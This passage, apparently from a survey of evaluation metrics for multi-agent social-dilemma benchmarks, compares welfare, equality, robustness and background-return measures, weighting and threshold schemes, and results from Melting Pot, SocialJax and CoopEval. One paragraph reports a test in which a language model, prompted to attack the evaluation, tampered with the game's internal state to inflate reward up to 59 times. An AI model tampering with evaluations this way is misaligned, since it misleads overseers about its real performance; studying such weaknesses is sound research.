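|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150, 120, 30 | 10, 6, 4, 0 | 320 | 0 | 14.5 |
| B | 100, 100, 100 | 40, 40, 40, 40 | 460 | 40 | 59.3 |
| C | 110, 110, 110 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 330 | 0 | 6.5 |

B ranks first on all three measures, but the order of A and C depends on the measure. C has the higher total, A has more than twice the Nash welfare, and their lowest returns are equal. The 1 inside the logarithm keeps a single zero return from making the whole product zero, but it also makes the result depend on the size of the game's reward units.

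The result also depends on whether evaluators average returns before or after they apply such a formula. If two players take turns at a costly job and earn 10 and 0 in one episode and 0 and 10 in the next, each episode has an equality of 0.5, but their average returns are perfectly equal. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* averages each agent's return over many episodes first, to separate turn-taking from fixed roles. To do the same in Melting Pot, an evaluator would have to follow individual agents rather than slots, because the agents in the slots change between episodes.

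### Robustness

The simplest measure of robustness is the self-play return minus the scenario return. For the prosocial V-MPO population of 2021 on Clean Up, the gap was 160.2 apples beside the free riders of SC 1 and −165.9 beside the altruists of SC 0. The gap was negative in SC 0 because the altruists were doing the cleaning, so it doesn't show that the agents were unusually robust. In zero-sum games the self-play return per player is always zero, so the gap is just the scenario return with its sign flipped. A population that never learned the game also has a small gap. The measure works best for comparing two populations that do equally well in self-play and meet the same bots.

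The worst-scenario score is the lowest normalized score across all scenarios. It resembles the security value in game theory, the return a player can guarantee against any opponent, but it covers only the opponents that the designers built. Noise also biases the score downward. If a population's true score is 1.0 in every scenario and each measured score has a standard error of 0.2, the lowest of nine scores will average about 0.70 and the lowest of 51 about 0.55, so a population looks more brittle just because it was tested on more scenarios. An evaluator can avoid this bias by using half of the episodes to find the worst scenario and the other half to score it.

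Separate resident and visitor scores are less straightforward than they look. The contest's public scenarios divide into 10 in resident mode and 12 in visitor mode, but a two-player scenario with one focal player and one bot belongs to neither. The two modes also use different bots. In Clean Up, free riders appear only in resident mode and unconditional altruists only in visitor mode, so a difference between the two averages could come from the kind of bot as easily as from the number of focal players. Running the same bots with several different splits between focal players and bots would separate the two effects.

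The universalization score is useful in fewer cases. It is zero by definition in a zero-sum game. In games with different roles, one policy may be unable to fill every slot, because Agapiou and colleagues allow roles to differ in what players see and which actions they can take. For a team that submits a single policy, the universalization score equals the self-play score.

### The 2021 study of the bots' returns

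Leibo and colleagues tried two of these measures, background return and background equality, on their baseline populations. They left out the zero-sum games because, they write, the focal population's effect on the bots is negative there by definition. More exactly, the effect is the opposite of the focal return, so a weak focal team helps the bots. They also left out every scenario in which focal players outnumbered bots, so that each remaining scenario had enough bots.

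Leibo and colleagues find it unsurprising that the bots earned higher average returns beside prosocial agents, because those agents had trained on the rewards of others. The exceptions were Chemistry and Collaborative Cooking, where the prosocial agents also did badly in training and in the universalization test. A low background return in those two cases is therefore a sign that the prosocial agents were incompetent, rather than that they exploited the bots.

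The prosocial versions usually did not reduce equality among the bots. The notable exception was Chicken, a game in which both players do worst if both defect. There the prosocial agents greatly increased the bots' average return and slightly increased inequality. Leibo and colleagues think this happened because the prosocial agents added cooperators to the game, and not every bot found one to pair up with or exploit.

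Such a fall in equality can occur even when every bot earns more. Suppose four bots each earn 2 beside selfish agents. Beside prosocial agents, two of them find a cooperator and earn 10, and the other two earn 4. Equality falls from 1 to 0.79. Papers that report equality should report the average return alongside it.

By dropping resident mode, the study misses cases in which a group of focal players faces one or two strangers, such as the contest episode in which two focal agents eliminated the only bot. The same filter would remove 10 of the contest's 22 public scenarios. A lone bot has no meaningful equality score, but its average return can be estimated reliably by running more episodes.

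The scale is also a problem. Leibo and colleagues rescaled the background returns between the lowest and highest in their pool, so a score of 0 means that the bots earned less beside this population than beside the others. It doesn't show that the focal players harmed them. To measure harm, an evaluator would need to know what the bots earn without the focal players, for example with more bots in the focal slots. This baseline would be imperfect too, because seven of the altruists from Clean Up would mostly clean with nobody there to benefit.

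### The case for one score and the case for several

The focal return is easy to interpret and defined in every scenario, whereas each measure above breaks down or becomes redundant somewhere in the suite. A metric fixed in advance also stops researchers from picking the one that favours their method. If two methods were really equally good and a researcher compared them on seven independent measures, the chance that at least one would show a difference at the 5% level is

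$$1 - 0.95^7 \approx 30\%.$$

There is also a moral reason. Reasonable people disagree about whether a welfare score should be the sum of returns, the return of the worst-off player or something in between, and using the focal score avoids having to choose.

Agents can also get a high welfare score for the wrong behavior. In Prisoner's Dilemma SC 2, for example, unconditional cooperators raise the total return by enriching the two defectors. Similarly, an agent that gave its apples to anyone who threatened it would have an excellent background return, and a developer who optimized only that number would have a reason to build one.

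Many of the contest entries with the highest focal returns left the bots with little. Trivedi and colleagues concluded in hindsight that using several welfare metrics would have better prevented antisocial behaviour. Re-ranking the old entries could not show what the teams would have built under different rules, because they had built their agents for the focal return. But the teams clearly responded to the rule they had, and there is no reason to think they would have ignored another one.

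Several scores help developers locate a fault. Gallego had two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, write programs that control ten agents in a cleaning game. After each of three rounds, the model saw either the average reward alone or the reward plus four social measures and their definitions. It was told to maximize reward in both cases. With the social measures, the group's reward per step was 2.75 rather than 1.79 for Gemini and 1.37 rather than 1.14 for Claude.

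Gallego's explanation is that reward can be equally low when too few agents clean, so the apples run out early, and when too many do, which leaves the cleaners worse off while others eat. A second and a third measure show which way to correct. In an apple-gathering game without this ambiguity, the extra measures made little difference. The experiment is small, with three runs per setting, and the results for the cleaning game overlap. The written definitions may also have helped on their own. All ten agents ran the same program, so the experiment does not test how they would treat agents running other programs.

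But publishing more measures doesn't make cheating much harder. In a separate test, Gallego prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to attack the evaluation, and it found five ways to tamper with the game's internal state. These raised the reward by up to 59 times and also improved the social measures.

The two sides have partly different purposes. A single score is hard to replace when comparing learning algorithms across fifty games. Leibo and colleagues themselves recommend looking at the bots' returns to anyone who wants to use the agents in practice, because harm to the bots may indicate harm to people.

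### Three invented entries

Suppose, as an invented example, that a contest publishes a focal score, a background score and a worst-scenario score for each entry. The background score places the bots' earnings on a fixed scale that runs from the least they earn beside any baseline to the most. The worst-scenario score is the entry's lowest focal score in any scenario.

| Entry | Focal | Background | Worst scenario |
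|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Q | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| R | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.1 |

P ranks first by focal score, followed by Q and then R. The ranking doesn't show that P left the bots with far less than Q did and nearly failed in at least one scenario, or that the bots did best with R. It is not clear from these numbers whether R is generous or merely easy to exploit, but its worst-scenario score of 0.1 gives some reason to suspect that it is easy to exploit.

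A weighted sum turns the three numbers back into one:

$$s = w_1 \cdot \text{focal} + w_2 \cdot \text{background} + w_3 \cdot \text{worst}, \qquad w_1 + w_2 + w_3 = 1.$$

Any of the three entries can win, depending on the weights.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Focal score only | P 1.20, Q 0.90, R 0.50 |
| Weights 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | P 1.01, Q 0.88, R 0.53 |
| Equal weights | Q 0.83, R 0.60, P 0.57 |
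| Weights 0.125, 0.875, 0 | R 1.11, Q 0.90, P 0.41 |
| Background and worst scenario at least 0.5, then focal score | Q first; P and R fail |
| Background at least 0.25 and worst scenario at least 0.15, then focal score | P, then Q; R fails |
| Pareto comparison | no order |

If the background and worst-scenario scores have equal weights, P ranks above Q only when the focal score has more than about 65% of the total weight. Weights of 0.125 on the focal score and 0.875 on the background score correspond to total return with one focal player and seven bots, provided that a point is worth the same reward on both scales. A contest that ranked entries by total return in such scenarios would choose R.

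A weighted sum also lets an entry make up for harming the bots by raising its own score. With equal weights, an entry that lowers the bots' score by 0.1 and raises its own by 0.2 gets a higher total. This may be acceptable for counting apples, but it is a strange rule for a test of cooperation.

Minimum thresholds prevent that trade. The evaluator first removes every entry whose background or worst-scenario score falls below its threshold, then ranks the rest by focal score. This keeps the focal ranking clear and disqualifies entries that harm others too much. Developers also have no reason to submit agents that let others exploit them, since they gain nothing from a background score far above the threshold. However, an entry whose true score lies exactly on a threshold fails about half the time because of noise, and, as the table shows, moderate changes to the thresholds change the winner.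 The organizers would have to set the thresholds before they see any results. They should also apply the background threshold only in scenarios where focal players can affect what the bots earn.

A Pareto comparison needs neither weights nor limits. One entry beats another only if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Here no entry beats any other: P has the best focal score, R has the best background score, and Q is ahead of both in the worst scenario. Without the background score, P and Q would both beat R. The comparison gets weaker with every added measure. For two entries whose $k$ measures are independent and never tie, the chance that one beats the other is

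$$2 \cdot \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^k,$$

which is 25% for three measures and under 2% for seven. That is useful for discarding clearly inferior entries, but it will rarely name a winner.

For a contest, thresholds seem the best of these options, because the organizers in 2023 wanted to rule out certain behaviour rather than maximize a quantity. Research papers don't have to pick a winner, so they can print the three columns.

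### What recent benchmarks report

*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) rebuilds nine social-dilemma games, most of them from Melting Pot, in software that trains agents at least 50 times faster. For each game it reports the return and one count of behaviour, such as coins of the player's own colour in Coins, river tiles cleaned in Clean Up, gold mined in Coop Mining, and apples left on the map in Commons Harvest.

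These counts are easy to understand, but a high count isn't always good. In Commons Harvest: Open, agents trained to care only about the others' rewards left about 38 apples on the map, compared with about 24 for agents trained on a shared reward. Yet the altruistic agents' return was only 254.5, against about 420 for the shared-reward agents, because they left apples for others who also left them. Guo and colleagues note that the count stays high even if the agents eat nothing.

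They also plot Schelling diagrams, which show the average return of a cooperator and of a defector for each possible number of cooperating co-players. They draw the diagrams by mixing agents trained on a shared reward with agents trained on their own reward. The diagrams come closer to a test of robustness than a single return does. In Commons Harvest: Open, for example, one defector severely cuts the others' returns.

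Other papers use four measures that Perolat and colleagues defined in 2017. Besides efficiency (the group's reward per step) and equality, they are

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bar{t}_i, \qquad P = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} A_t,$$

where $\bar{t}_i$ is the average time step at which player $i$ collects a reward, $A_t$ is the number of players not sitting out a penalty at step $t$, and $H$ is the length of the episode. $S$ is called sustainability and $P$ peace. Sustainability favours groups that don't use up the apples early, but a group that harvests slowly also gets a high value. In Gallego's apple-gathering game, a simple learning algorithm had a sustainability of 508.2 and an efficiency of 0.77, while the best programs written by Gemini had 502.7 and 4.59.

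*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) computes all four measures from the game's original rewards, even when the experimenters change the rewards during training, so that the changes don't inflate the results. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) applies the equality index to labour as well as income. In Clean Up, this would reveal a group in which one agent does all the cleaning.

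SocialJax and Gallego's benchmark have no separate background population, so their welfare measures describe how agents treat other members of their own group, the part of the contest problem that needed the least attention. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of language models, comes closer to Melting Pot here. It has six models play four social dilemmas in every possible combination, with and without devices such as repeated play or binding contracts. It sets 0 at the payoff when everyone defects and 1 at the payoff when everyone cooperates, which avoids the very low floor that made the Melting Pot scores for Coins look good.

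They publish up to three results for each model: its mean payoff across all combinations of co-players, its deviation-rating rank, and what they call its fitness. To calculate fitness, they start with equal numbers of each model, let the models that earn more take a larger share of the population over 1,000 steps, and then measure what each model would earn in the final population.

The mean and the fitness can differ a lot. In repeated games, the average payoff was 0.59 when all six models were equally common and 0.99 after the population had adapted. In a public-goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B came second by mean payoff but second to last by fitness, because the co-players it had profited from became rare. With contracts, the version of Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning had a mean of 1.14, more than it could earn if everyone cooperated. No outcome in these four games has a higher total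 payoff than full cooperation, so its co-players must have earned less than 1 on average. After the population adapted, the model's payoff fell to 1.00.
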